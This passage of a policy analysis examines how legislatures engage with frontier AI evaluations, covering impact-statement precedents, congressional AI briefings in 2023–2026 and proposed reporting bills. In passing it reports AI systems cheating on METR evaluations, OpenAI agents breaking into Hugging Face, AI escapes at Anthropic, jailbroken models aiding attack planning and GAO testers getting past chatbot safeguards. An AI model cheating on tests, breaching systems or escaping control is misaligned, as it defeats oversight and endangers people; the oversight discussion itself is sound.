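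The statements probably change some projects, but there is no good estimate of how many they change or improve. The law covers federal agencies across the country, so there is no obvious group of similar projects without it to use as a comparison. An agency may redesign a road before publishing its first draft because it expects objections, and comparing the draft and final plans would then miss the main effect. The agency may also change the road because of a separate law on water or endangered species.

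The effect on the documents is clearer. A judge can more easily check whether an environmental impact statement covers a subject than whether an official thought about it, so a cautious agency covers everything. The Supreme Court complained in the Seven County case that fear of lawsuits had made the statements longer and slower to prepare. A similar duty for AI would give developers and agencies a reason to write even longer assessments, which even fewer legislators would read.

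The law also doesn't bind Congress. It covers agencies' proposals for legislation, but members can ignore the statement or pass a bill without one.

### Minority impact statements in Iowa

In 2007, Iowa lawmakers learned that their state had the widest gap of any state between its Black and white imprisonment rates. The next year, state representative Wayne Ford wrote a law that requires a minority impact statement, a forecast of how certain criminal justice bills would affect minorities. He and his colleagues modelled it partly on environmental impact statements, according to Bleeding Heartland's *Minority impact statements in Iowa* (2020). The law covers bills that create a crime or change penalties, sentencing, parole or probation, and neither chamber is supposed to debate such a bill before the statement is ready.

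The Associated Press reviewed 61 statements from the law's first years. The Maine Legislature has published the counts in a summary of the evidence.

| Predicted effect on minorities | Bills | Became law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disproportionate harm | 26 | 6 | 23% |
| No effect or a benefit | 35 | 14 | 40% |

Hanson (2015) reported in *1st racial-impact law seen as having modest effect in Iowa* that the review concluded the law appeared to have a "modest effect" and that the statements had helped defeat some harmful bills. The counts don't prove this, though it may be true. If the bills with bad forecasts had passed at the same rate as the others, about ten would have become law instead of six. With numbers this small, a difference of four could easily be due to chance.

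The two groups of bills differ in more than their forecasts. A bill that would send more Black people to prison usually creates a crime or lengthens sentences, so it also costs money and attracts opponents who care about prisons or budgets. These bills came with statements on prison numbers and cost as well as the racial forecast, and any of the three could have discouraged legislators from passing them. Different parties also controlled the two chambers for most of the period, which makes any controversial bill more likely to fail. A fairer test would have analysts forecast the effects of bills from before 2008 and check whether those that would have sent more Black people to prison were already failing more often.

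Some sponsors may have softened their bills after seeing the forecast, or dropped an idea because they knew what the forecast would be. Pass rates would miss both effects, so they may understate the law's effect. There is also some doubt about the forecasts, because a researcher who helps write them said the work can involve guesswork, the Daily Herald reported.

Data on Iowa's prisons don't settle whether racial impact statements reduced racial disparities in imprisonment. A study by the Simpson College Urban Studies Institute (2018) looked at 52 bills from 2009 to 2013, of which 16 passed, and found that African Americans made up 26% of the state's prisoners throughout. But few people in prison in those years would have been sentenced under laws passed after 2008, so an early effect would have been surprising. Over a longer period, the disparity narrowed. Black Iowans were 13.6 times more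 likely than white Iowans to be in prison in 2007 and 9.3 times more likely in 2019, according to Axios' *How racial impact statements improved Iowa prison rates* (2024). The causal claim in that title is too strong, since racial gaps in imprisonment also narrowed nationally. The ratio can also fall while the Black share of prisoners stays the same, if the Black share of the population grows.

A later bill shows that a majority can pass legislation despite an unfavourable forecast. In 2021 the Iowa House added tougher penalties for protest-related offences to a bill on police discipline. The legislature's analysts found that Black people were already overrepresented among those convicted of seven of the nine crimes involved, and predicted a racial impact if this continued. The House passed the bill anyway, according to Bleeding Heartland's *Policing bill would worsen Iowa's justice system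 disparities* (2021), and the governor signed a version that June. Republicans, who controlled both chambers by then, had complied with the law on forecasts, which requires one before debate but doesn't require anyone to respond to it.

At least eight other states had adopted impact statements of this kind by 2024. Iowa is the closest precedent for an AI rule because its legislators receive a technical forecast about a specific bill. The statement is attached to the bill, so members don't have to look for it, as they would for a system card on a company's website. But Iowa's analysts had years of conviction records, while anyone forecasting the effect of an AI bill would have to use tests of models that developers may soon replace.

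### Defaults, reasons and reviewers

The feature of these mandates with the best evidence is a default, an outcome that follows unless someone acts to change it. Besides the Kentucky results, Albright cites a 2024 study by Hausman of US immigration detention, in which release rates halved after the authorities stopped recommending release. The risk predictions changed at the same time, so the recommendations may not explain the whole fall. An older study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl used errors in calculating recommended prison sentences. When a recommendation was mistakenly too high or too low, judges' sentences moved as well.

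The sentencing study also gives reason for caution, because a default can spread errors as effectively as good advice. If a rule had restricted any AI model with a time horizon above 40 hours, METR's choice of how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating would have determined whether the rule applied to that model.

Legislatures have sometimes changed their own defaults. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission drew up a list of military bases to close, and the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution to stop them, which it never did. Members whose districts lost a base could blame the commission, much as Kentucky's judges could blame the legislature. However, Congress had already agreed that it needed to close some bases, and it has no similar agreement on AI.

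A duty to give reasons is useful only if giving a bad reason has consequences. Kentucky judges could override the recommendation with two words, which may help explain why they gradually returned to their old habits. *Judging Risk*, an article in the California Law Review, found that judges vary widely in how they use risk assessments. It also notes that criminal justice lacks detailed rules for how judges should use them and standards for reviewing how they do. A legislature could require a committee to answer an assessment's main findings in writing before a vote, which Iowa's law does not do. The answer might be boilerplate, but it would at least show whether the committee had understood the test results.

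Courts regularly review whether an agency considered the evidence, but they don't do this for Congress, and a chamber's majority can usually waive its own rules. The exceptions are rules that a single member or a large minority can enforce, such as the Senate's reading requirement and Paul's proposed waiting period. A similar right to insist on a briefing or a written answer would be hard for the majority to ignore, but the members with the most reason to use it would be those who wanted to delay the bill, including some with no interest in the assessment.

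## Briefings on frontier AI and what legislators did next

Members of Congress are not required to attend briefings on AI, but many have attended at least one since 2023. They have heard from company executives, academics, campaigners and officials, often behind closed doors. Organisers hope these briefings lead to action. Judging whether they do requires knowing who briefed whom, what the attendees did next, and whether they would have done the same without the briefing.

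### The closed forums of 2023

In the 2023–2024 Congress, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised three briefings for all senators, one of them classified, and nine private meetings called the AI Insight Forums, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. More than 60 senators attended the first forum, in September 2023, nearly three times the number who claimed to have read the National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq.

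Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, was one of a few academics and campaigners at the forum, among many technology executives. In MIT Technology Review's *An inside look at Congress's first AI regulation forum* (2023), she recalled that senators asked the guests prepared questions, while Schumer and the Republican Mike Rounds steered the conversation. She thought it was more of an "informational rallying effort" than a serious discussion of policy, and that Schumer's team had invited famous executives to attract senators, who did come. She also noticed some senators repeating the executives' claims to reporters afterwards, including a prediction by Bill Gates that AI would solve hunger. Briefings can spread companies' promotional claims as easily as test results, and when a session is closed, people outside the room can't object during it.

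In 2024 a bipartisan working group that Schumer had formed recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and on safeguards. Scripps News reported in September 2026 that Congress had done little to follow up. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed while Schumer led the Senate, despite support from both parties. In 2025 Congress passed a law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, but that law has little to do with the risks of frontier models.

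Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning the negotiations. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) partly blame the secrecy, arguing that without public hearings, neither the press nor voters understood the proposals or the need for them. They had objected to the format before the forums began, so they aren't neutral judges of how it turned out. Openness may not have been enough either, since a bill on children's online safety has also stalled repeatedly despite plenty of public attention to the subject. Their complaint that the Senate never released a full account of the forums is stronger, because nobody can now check what senators learned.

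Whatever senators learned at the forums didn't last long. In 2026 the Democratic senator Andy Kim told Raw Story that in his year and a half there, the Senate had yet to develop real "depth and understanding" about AI. New members miss one-off briefings. Kim, for example, joined the Senate in December 2024, after the forums had ended. The members who did attend heard about models that are now obsolete.

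### Company briefings and a demonstration

Congress became interested again in April 2026, after Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos Preview model to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. On April 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave a classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The briefings covered the companies' new models, what these could mean for the security of critical infrastructure, and a memo in which the White House accused China of copying American models on an "industrial scale". OpenAI said it held several briefings with House and Senate committees that week.

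The audience was all aides, which may have been sensible because aides write questions and draft amendments. But no public action by the committee can be traced to these two sessions, perhaps partly because they were classified and staff can't quote what they heard. The companies also had their own interests. Both were working to get federal agencies access to their models, and a company whose models China may be copying would welcome the government's help.

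In another briefing the same week, presenters showed members of the committee how jailbroken AI models, whose safeguards someone has bypassed, could help a person plan a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, told reporters afterwards that what he had seen after "a short amount of time typing in questions" was "very scary". He wanted guardrails and thought Congress and the executive branch should work on them with the industry, A News reported.

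Pfluger's statement is a public position, the second outcome step. It is unusually easy to link to a briefing because he made it as he left and referred to what he had just watched. But it was one member's first reaction, and he didn't name a bill. A demonstration like this also leaves out information a legislator would need, such as how often the method works and how much more the model provides than a search engine.

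A House Oversight subcommittee held a looser event in April, a roundtable with executives, academics and think-tank staff. The Associated Press described members of both parties raising their own worries. James Walkinshaw asked about federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots, William Timmons about fake pornography, and John McGuire about AI that might refuse to take part in lethal military action. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race meant "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, didn't think AI would kill everyone but urged the government to pay for safety research. Eric Burlison asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies.

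Given this range of questions, it is unsurprising that no particular action followed. The members' worries pointed to half a dozen different laws, and the roundtable, unlike Zelizer's briefings, wasn't about specific bills.

On April 29 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, hosted a livestreamed panel of about 75 minutes at the Capitol with two scientists from North America and two from China. Sanders said that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that all four guests agreed that prominent warnings about AI were not overstated, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Many experts disagree, but a legislator who watched only this panel wouldn't have learned that.

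Republicans had private meetings too. In June Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, was due to dine with Republican senators after declining to testify at a public hearing on AI. His Democratic critic Elizabeth Warren complained about this in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators*. One dinner isn't much evidence, but if the parties mostly hear from people they already like, more briefings could push them further apart.

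### September 2026

The busiest period for briefings on AI risk came in September, and the order of events matters for judging what the briefings did.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By September 4 | Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
| September 8 | The researcher Jacob Coxon quits Anthropic and publicly accuses it and OpenAI of recklessness |
| September 10 | Reports that senators from both parties may introduce a safety bill the next week |
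| September 12 | Anthropic's chief executive calls for slower development |
| September 14 | The Senate returns from recess, and Schumer demands a classified briefing for all senators |
| September 15 | The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for curbs on AI, holds an assembly in Washington |
| September 16 | Hinton and two others brief members behind closed doors |
| September 23 | Sanders and Casar formally unveil their bill |
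| September 29 | Senator Ted Cruz blocks a safety bill on the Senate floor |

Schumer wanted senior officials to explain how the Trump administration was testing powerful models, keeping technology from China and preparing for cyberattacks that use AI, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). Some of his colleagues had been trying to get similar information for weeks. On August 3, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it limits access to advanced models. By then the White House had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating those models but hadn't said what it contained or who had seen it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

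There seems to be no public report that Schumer's briefing took place. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democrats were still pressing the White House about the framework three weeks after he asked for the briefing. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that they hadn't got what they wanted. Officials can stop senators from repeating a full answer by giving it in a secure room, which leaves a public letter as the only way to get the information out.

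Hinton's briefing did take place. The week before, Curi (2026) reported in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* that Sanders had invited every senator by letter to a one-hour session with Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute and had also been on Sanders's April panel. Cotra had helped METR investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so she could discuss that incident from direct knowledge of the evidence.

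Both House members and senators attended, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator there. Nobody testified under oath or kept a transcript, so the public account comes from what participants later told reporters, according to HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο*, which relies on NBC News. Hinton told them that AI had begun to design better AI, and he gave Congress "maybe a year" to put safeguards in place. He called the Hugging Face breach a "little Chernobyl". He also favoured a law requiring developers to build in a way to shut down their models. Rand Paul, who apparently did not attend, objected that this could hurt innovation.

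Afterwards Warren said there were only minutes left to gain real control over AI agents. Ted Lieu said that humans should control AI and not the reverse, and Sanders saw a growing sense of urgency among members of Congress, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*. Sanders had organised the event to create that urgency, so he was not a neutral judge of it. Lieu already backed a bill on shutting down AI systems and had made nearly the same remark to CNN before the briefing.

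The House then left to campaign. A week after the briefing, Sanders and Casar unveiled legislation to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, as PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported. On September 29, Democratic Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a different safety bill by unanimous consent, and Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, objected. Speaker Mike Johnson had lunch with Trump and leading technology executives the same day. Afterward he promised "steady hands at the wheel" and no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

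### Fewer findings from the government

The government published less about its own tests as members' interest grew. The Commerce Department has a small centre, CAISSI (until recently CAISI), that tests frontier models and used to report publicly on some of them. In June, administration officials told it to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order. It could still test models and share results inside the government. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* describes a struggle over control of the evaluations, in which security officials wanted more say.

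Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. By the autumn the centre still wasn't publishing and had no permanent head. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

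Some results should probably stay secret, since a detailed account of how a model attacks a network could help an attacker. But legislators can quote a public report in a hearing, give it to an outside expert, and compare it with the developer's system card. Without such reports, legislators depend more on companies and on campaigners, who have only public information unless a company gives them access.

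In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) posed as ordinary users of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT and tried to get help with an attack. They randomly assigned two of the services to a scenario with an explosive device and two to an attack on the power grid. All four refused some requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators still got usable information from each in under 12 hours of testing and used it to put together plans they judged largely viable, MeriTalk reported. The plans also drew on outside sources and the investigators' own experience.

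Anthropic pointed out that the tests involved too few trials to be statistically significant or to support comparisons between services, and GAO agreed. Investigators with only a 50% chance of getting past each service's safeguards would still succeed with all four about one time in 16, so four successes in four tries can easily mislead. But even a few successes show that someone can get past the safeguards, which is what the senator who had asked for the tests most wanted to know.

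When GAO released the report on November 18, Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, promised that her committee would hold an early hearing in the new Congress on the dangers AI poses to domestic security and essential services such as the power grid. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a legislator committing to a specific next step after a government assessment. But the report was not the only reason for her promise. Hassan already cared enough about the subject to request the audit, and she could promise a hearing only because she was about to chair the Homeland Security Committee. WOKV's *Senators investigate whether Health Secretary RFK Jr. lied to Congress* reported that Democrats had won both chambers in the November elections.

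The report also came out after the companies had replaced many of their models. GAO tested the services in the spring, finished writing in October and published a month later. This delay matters less for a hearing on whether safeguards can fail than for a decision about one model.

The day after the GAO report came out, a group of House members announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group through which any member can work on the subject. Seven of its 26 founders are Republicans. Its co-chairs are Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. They plan to have AI developers, independent experts and government officials brief members, and they want to help members who don't sit on the relevant committees (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

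The founders make up 6% of the House. Still, the caucus attracted more Republicans than Hinton's briefing attracted Republican senators, perhaps because its stated aim is "targeted" rules that don't hold back innovation. The launch statement gives the Hugging Face breach and similar escapes at Anthropic as reasons for the caucus, and cites polling from the elections. In this case, then, legislators who were already worried arranged for more briefings. Any later count will therefore show that briefings are correlated with bills sponsored by caucus members, whether or not the briefings have any effect.

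### One parliamentarian at a time in Britain

In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI briefs politicians individually. Leticia García Martínez, who led this work, wrote in May 2025 that she had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians since late 2024. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, about as many in the Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The group requests a meeting, explains why many researchers fear losing control of very powerful AI, and asks the politician to support its campaign publicly. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

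These counts are impressive for a small organisation, and they suggest that British politicians, like the state legislators Zelizer approached, will often accept a personal offer to explain something. But they are weak evidence of persuasion. ControlAI wants strict limits on superintelligence and takes money from donors who share its concern, so it has reason to publicise every signature. A politician who agrees to discuss the dangers of AI with a group called ControlAI may already be inclined to sign.

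A signature also shows only what a politician did after being asked. Most of the parliamentarians whom ControlAI never met were not asked to sign, and some would have signed in response to a two-line email. The difference in signing between those it briefed and those it didn't therefore combines the effect of the explanation with the effect of the request. The veteran in Zelizer's second experiment also got most of his meetings, but they had no detectable effect.

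### Did the briefings cause any of this?

Several of the actions that look like results of a briefing began before it. Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence nearly two weeks before Hinton's briefing, and its formal unveiling, a week after the briefing, was already planned. On September 15, Sanders told almost 300 people at the Future of Life Institute's assembly that he would introduce the bill the following week (KPCW, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, 2026). Talks on a bipartisan Senate bill were under way by September 10 (Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). Hinton can't have prompted either bill, though he may have made some senators more willing to support them.

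Incidents are a better explanation for much of the activity. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* attributes Congress's interest to them, and the caucus gave them as its reason for existing. Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Van Hollen both wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach before Hinton came to the Capitol. But incidents don't explain the timing well on their own. OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach in July, and at the start of September Congress had done almost nothing about it, though twenty representatives had asked Johnson for hearings. A congressional aide quoted in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) said that request and others like it had vanished "into the August recess void".

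Over the next two weeks, Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace, and the Senate returned from recess. Senators give speeches, hold briefings and try to pass bills when they are in Washington, so a good deal of what happened in mid-September might have happened anyway. Anyone who compares the weeks before and after the Hinton briefing is also comparing the last days of a recess with a working Senate.

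Lobbyists were active in the same weeks. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the result would leave the industry to police itself. Members were also campaigning for re-election while voters grew uneasy about AI and data centres. Hickok and Rotenberg note that more than half of midterm voters called these a crucial or major factor in their choice. In the state-level experiments, learning what voters wanted changed legislators' votes far more clearly than any technical briefing did, so the elections may well have influenced members more than the briefings from Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra combined.

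Members also chose whether to attend, just as senators chose whether to read the Iraq NIE. The senators at Hinton's briefing were almost all Democrats and independents, who were more likely to support a safety bill anyway. Kennedy is the more interesting case, but he is only one senator, and he also chose to go when his Republican colleagues didn't.

The same doubts apply to meetings that seem to have prevented action. More than two weeks before his September 29 lunch with technology executives, Johnson had told CNN that Congress shouldn't rush in, so it isn't clear that the executives talked him out of legislation. They may have given him better arguments for his position, or just an occasion to repeat it.

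Most of the Senate came to the first forum and no major AI law followed, so the history since 2023 rules out the strongest claim for briefings, that Congress will act once enough members have heard the facts. Cruz, for example, told Raw Story in 2026 that AI had "very real downside risks", and he said he was working on his own bill about catastrophic risk. But he blocked Warner's bill because he thought it gave too much power to a new safety board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted any federal standards to deal with state AI laws as well. Another session with Hinton would be unlikely to settle a disagreement about who should regulate.

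### A comparison that could tell

The new caucus would be well placed to measure the effect of briefings, because it plans to offer them to members who haven't sought them out. If it can't brief everybody at once, it could draw lots to decide who gets the first offers. Members who wait would live through the same incidents, resignations and elections as those offered briefings first, so comparing the two groups could help separate the effect of the briefings from the effect of those events.

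One bill wouldn't be enough. Suppose that half of the House's 435 members get an offer, and that 15% of them cosponsor the bill against 10% of the rest, about the effect that Zelizer found. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 218 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 217) ≈ 0.032

or 3.2 percentage points. If briefings did nothing, chance would still produce a gap of at least five points in one direction or the other about one time in nine. Zelizer got round this by using many bills and giving each legislator a random few of them. With ten AI bills, and each member briefed on five, there would be 4,350 pairs of member and bill, and the standard error would fall to about one point. In practice it would be somewhat larger, since a member who signs one AI bill is more likely to sign another. Explaining five bills may sound like a lot to ask, but Zelizer covered four in 15 minutes.

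ControlAI could run an even simpler test on the people who agree to meet it. It could email a random half of them before the meeting to ask for their signature, and email the other half afterwards. Everyone would have chosen to attend and would get the same request, so a higher rate of signing in the second group would be due to the briefing. If both groups signed at the same rate, the briefing made no difference, and ControlAI could save time by sending only the email.

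Neither design shows whether members use the content of a briefing or just leave more alarmed. To test this, presenters could give randomly chosen groups different public but little-known findings, such as GAO's account of its grid scenario for one group and METR's trouble with cheating for another. They could then look for each finding in members' questions, letters and amendments. Hinton's call for a way to shut models down would not have worked for this test, because a House bill already contained the idea.

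These experiments would all measure average effects, which may miss the legislators with the most influence. Even if briefings had won Warner's bill another 20 supporters in September, Cruz could still have stopped it by objecting. There is only one chair of the Commerce Committee and one Speaker of the House, so researchers can't study them with a randomised experiment. Evidence about them will have to come from what they ask for, what objections they state, and whether those objections change when someone answers them.

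## Proposals to require engagement with frontier AI evaluations

The new House caucus can invite members to a briefing but can't make them come. Laws can go further, but those passed or proposed by December 2026 mostly specify whom a developer must inform and how quickly, and place few duties on legislators. They include laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union on how developers must report the risks of their models, and several bills before Congress.

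### Who receives the findings

The three state laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls their transparency provisions "substantially identical". They require large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and to tell the government about serious incidents. Illinois also requires audits by an outside firm paid by the developer. The EU AI Act requires companies with the most powerful models to evaluate them and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

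Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938; U.S. Senate, 2025) in September 2025. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. They turned its provisions on frontier models into the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July.

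*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three more proposals had appeared by early December. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte; Don Beyer and two colleagues had released a draft SAFE AI Act; and Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. Anthropic was also showing lawmakers its own draft.

| Law or bill | Who receives the findings | What they receive, and when | Who must act or reply |
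|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The public and state agencies | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, incident reports | Developers must follow their own frameworks |
| SB 315 | The public and the state | The same, plus outside audits | Developers must follow their own frameworks |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office | Test results, documentation and incident reports | The Commission can demand changes |
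| S. 2938 | The Energy Department, the developer and Congress | A test report for the developer; a plan for Congress within 360 days, then yearly updates | Developers must take part before they release a model |
| Great American AI Act draft | The public and the Commerce Department | Safety frameworks, model cards, incident reports and regular audits | Perhaps nobody, even after a bad audit |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | The public, the Commerce Department and Congress | Outside assessments at least every six months; a yearly incident summary for Congress from 2028 | Developers must answer an assessment within 14 days |
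| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The Commerce Department | Outside evaluations and wider incident reports | The government could block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Test results before a company uses or releases a model | Commerce could block the release |
| MONITOR Act | The Commerce Department | Outside evaluations before release | Commerce must approve the release |
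| Anthropic's draft | The public and the Commerce Department | Reports on new models; warnings of imminent danger within 72 hours | Commerce could ask a judge to halt a model |

How much legislators can learn from what a developer publishes depends on the company. Bullock points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones framework in general terms, while its competitors typically disclose more.

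Legislators also receive some reports directly. From 2027, California's emergency-services office must send the state legislature a yearly summary of incidents, anonymised and aggregated. The European Commission must report periodically to the European Parliament on how the AI Act is working. These reports could help legislators judge whether the law needs changing, but they would not show what a particular evaluation found.

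### What two of the federal bills would give Congress

Hawley's bill does the most to inform Congress. One of its stated purposes is to give Congress the data it needs to oversee AI. The Energy Department would have to start a testing programme within 90 days and submit a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, which leaves about nine months for testing. The plan would summarise the results, including any signs that models deceive their developers or copy themselves, and recommend standards, licences or new agencies.

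The plan would suit decisions about how to regulate AI in general, because it would link test results to options for a law. It would be less useful for judging a specific model, because the department would update it once a year and a developer can replace a model after ten weeks. The department would send the formal report on each test to the model's developer, while Congress would get the summary. Members would not have to read the plan, hold a hearing on it or respond to it.

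Most of the FRONTIER Act's reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier, an outside organisation that assesses whether their precautions are adequate. Within 14 days of receiving an assessment, the developer would have to describe in writing how it will carry out the recommendations. The verifier would then have a week to judge whether that plan is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings and the verifier's judgment, and publish a redacted copy of the assessment. A developer that missed these deadlines could pay up to $1 million a day.

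The bill's engagement mandates require the developer to reply, the verifier to assess the reply, and the Under Secretary to review every incident report a developer submits. The verifier's lead assessor must also certify that the assessment omits nothing material, but no legislator would have to certify having read it.

The bill would give Congress a yearly report on serious incidents, starting in January 2028. The report would combine and anonymise the incidents and leave out anything that might reveal trade secrets or endanger security. If it listed four incidents involving loss of control, a member couldn't tell whether all four happened at one company, which would be more worrying than one at each of four companies. News of an incident in early January could also take almost a year to reach Congress, and by then a developer that releases a model every ten weeks would have released about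 five more. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the individual incident reports.

The yearly count would also depend on what qualifies as an incident. One of the bill's four categories is "loss of control" of a model, which it doesn't define further. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, the incidents it covers still had no settled definition. If companies interpret a vague category differently, a rise in the count could reflect more honest reporting rather than more danger.

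GAO would send two committees a separate yearly report on the market for verifiers, including whether there are enough of them and whether they are independent of the AI industry. Members need to know both before they trust an assessment, but the report wouldn't have to cover what the assessments found. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would have had GAO evaluate the government's own adoption of AI and look for laws that burden AI innovation, tasks even further from AI risk.

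Hawley's bill and the first FRONTIER Act therefore mostly support the impression that AI bills inform regulators rather than legislators, although both would send Congress something every year. It is less certain whether the newer bills fit this pattern. Hashim and colleagues describe companies' duties and the Commerce Department's powers without mentioning reports to Congress, but large bills often require a few.

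Supporters of regulation also tend to focus on the regulator. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate that "neither the public nor lawmakers" had meaningful insight into what AI models can do. They asked for mandatory, independent and transparent evaluations, but not for anyone to explain the results to lawmakers. Another House bill would have the government track AI systems that help build better ones. One of its leading supporters, quoted by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, said it would give the Commerce Department's standards agency "the visibility it needs".

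### Leaving it to the regulator

Legislators may not need to see the evaluations. Congress doesn't read the trial data for each new drug, because it created an agency to do so. Bullock similarly thinks the federal government should start building AI expertise now, since it can't do so within a few months in a crisis, and that officials should have the power to set detailed rules. A regulator with evaluators inside the companies, as in the SAFE AI Act, could act before a model is released, whereas members of Congress usually learn about it afterwards.

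This is a good argument against asking all 535 members of Congress to study every system card. But even a strong regulator would leave Congress with important decisions. The FRONTIER Act covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and its heavier duties apply only to companies above set levels of revenue and spending. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If smaller models became dangerous, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

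The bill would also require officials and verifiers to make a political judgment, because it treats a developer's precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. Two people who agree on every test result could still disagree about how many jobs or medical discoveries would justify a 1% chance of a disaster. Legislators don't have to make that judgment for each model, but they have good reason to check how others are making it.

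Some bills also set a date by which Congress must decide whether to continue a measure. Hawley's testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the Great American AI Act draft would block certain state AI laws for three years, after which Congress could extend the ban. Such deadlines could increase engagement by tying the evaluations to a vote, and a committee could schedule its briefings for the months beforehand.

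A regulator can also stop reporting. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre stopped publishing its assessments in June, and Congress did not start asking why until August. If a statute had required the centre to report to named committees by a fixed date, the committees would have known immediately that a report was missing. The administration could still have sent a report with little in it, or missed the deadline, as agencies often do.

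### Proposals aimed at members

Other proposals concern Congress itself. They vary widely in how much they would require of individual members, and some have a precedent but no obvious AI equivalent.

| Proposal | Who proposed it, or the nearest example | What a member would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Senate select committee on AI | Ruben Gallego, Ben Ray Luján and John Hickenlooper | Serve if appointed |
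| Joint committee on AI | Chris Van Hollen | Serve if appointed |
| Commission on AI and work | Mark Warner and Mike Rounds | Ten members would help to write two reports |
| Technology assessment office | Mark Takano and Thom Tillis, in 2019 bills | Nothing |
| AI training | The House's compulsory training on workplace rights | Complete a course |
| Briefing before a vote | Schumer's request for a briefing for all senators | Attend, or accept that colleagues may notice |
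| Certified reading | Rand Paul's bill, which covers legislation only | Sign a statement |

Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Senate leaders on September 9 for a select committee (one that a chamber sets up for a particular subject) on AI. Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, also asked for one two weeks later. He argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" and that task forces and caucuses can't replace an institution with its own expertise (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). His letter didn't specify who would sit on the committee or exactly what it would cover.

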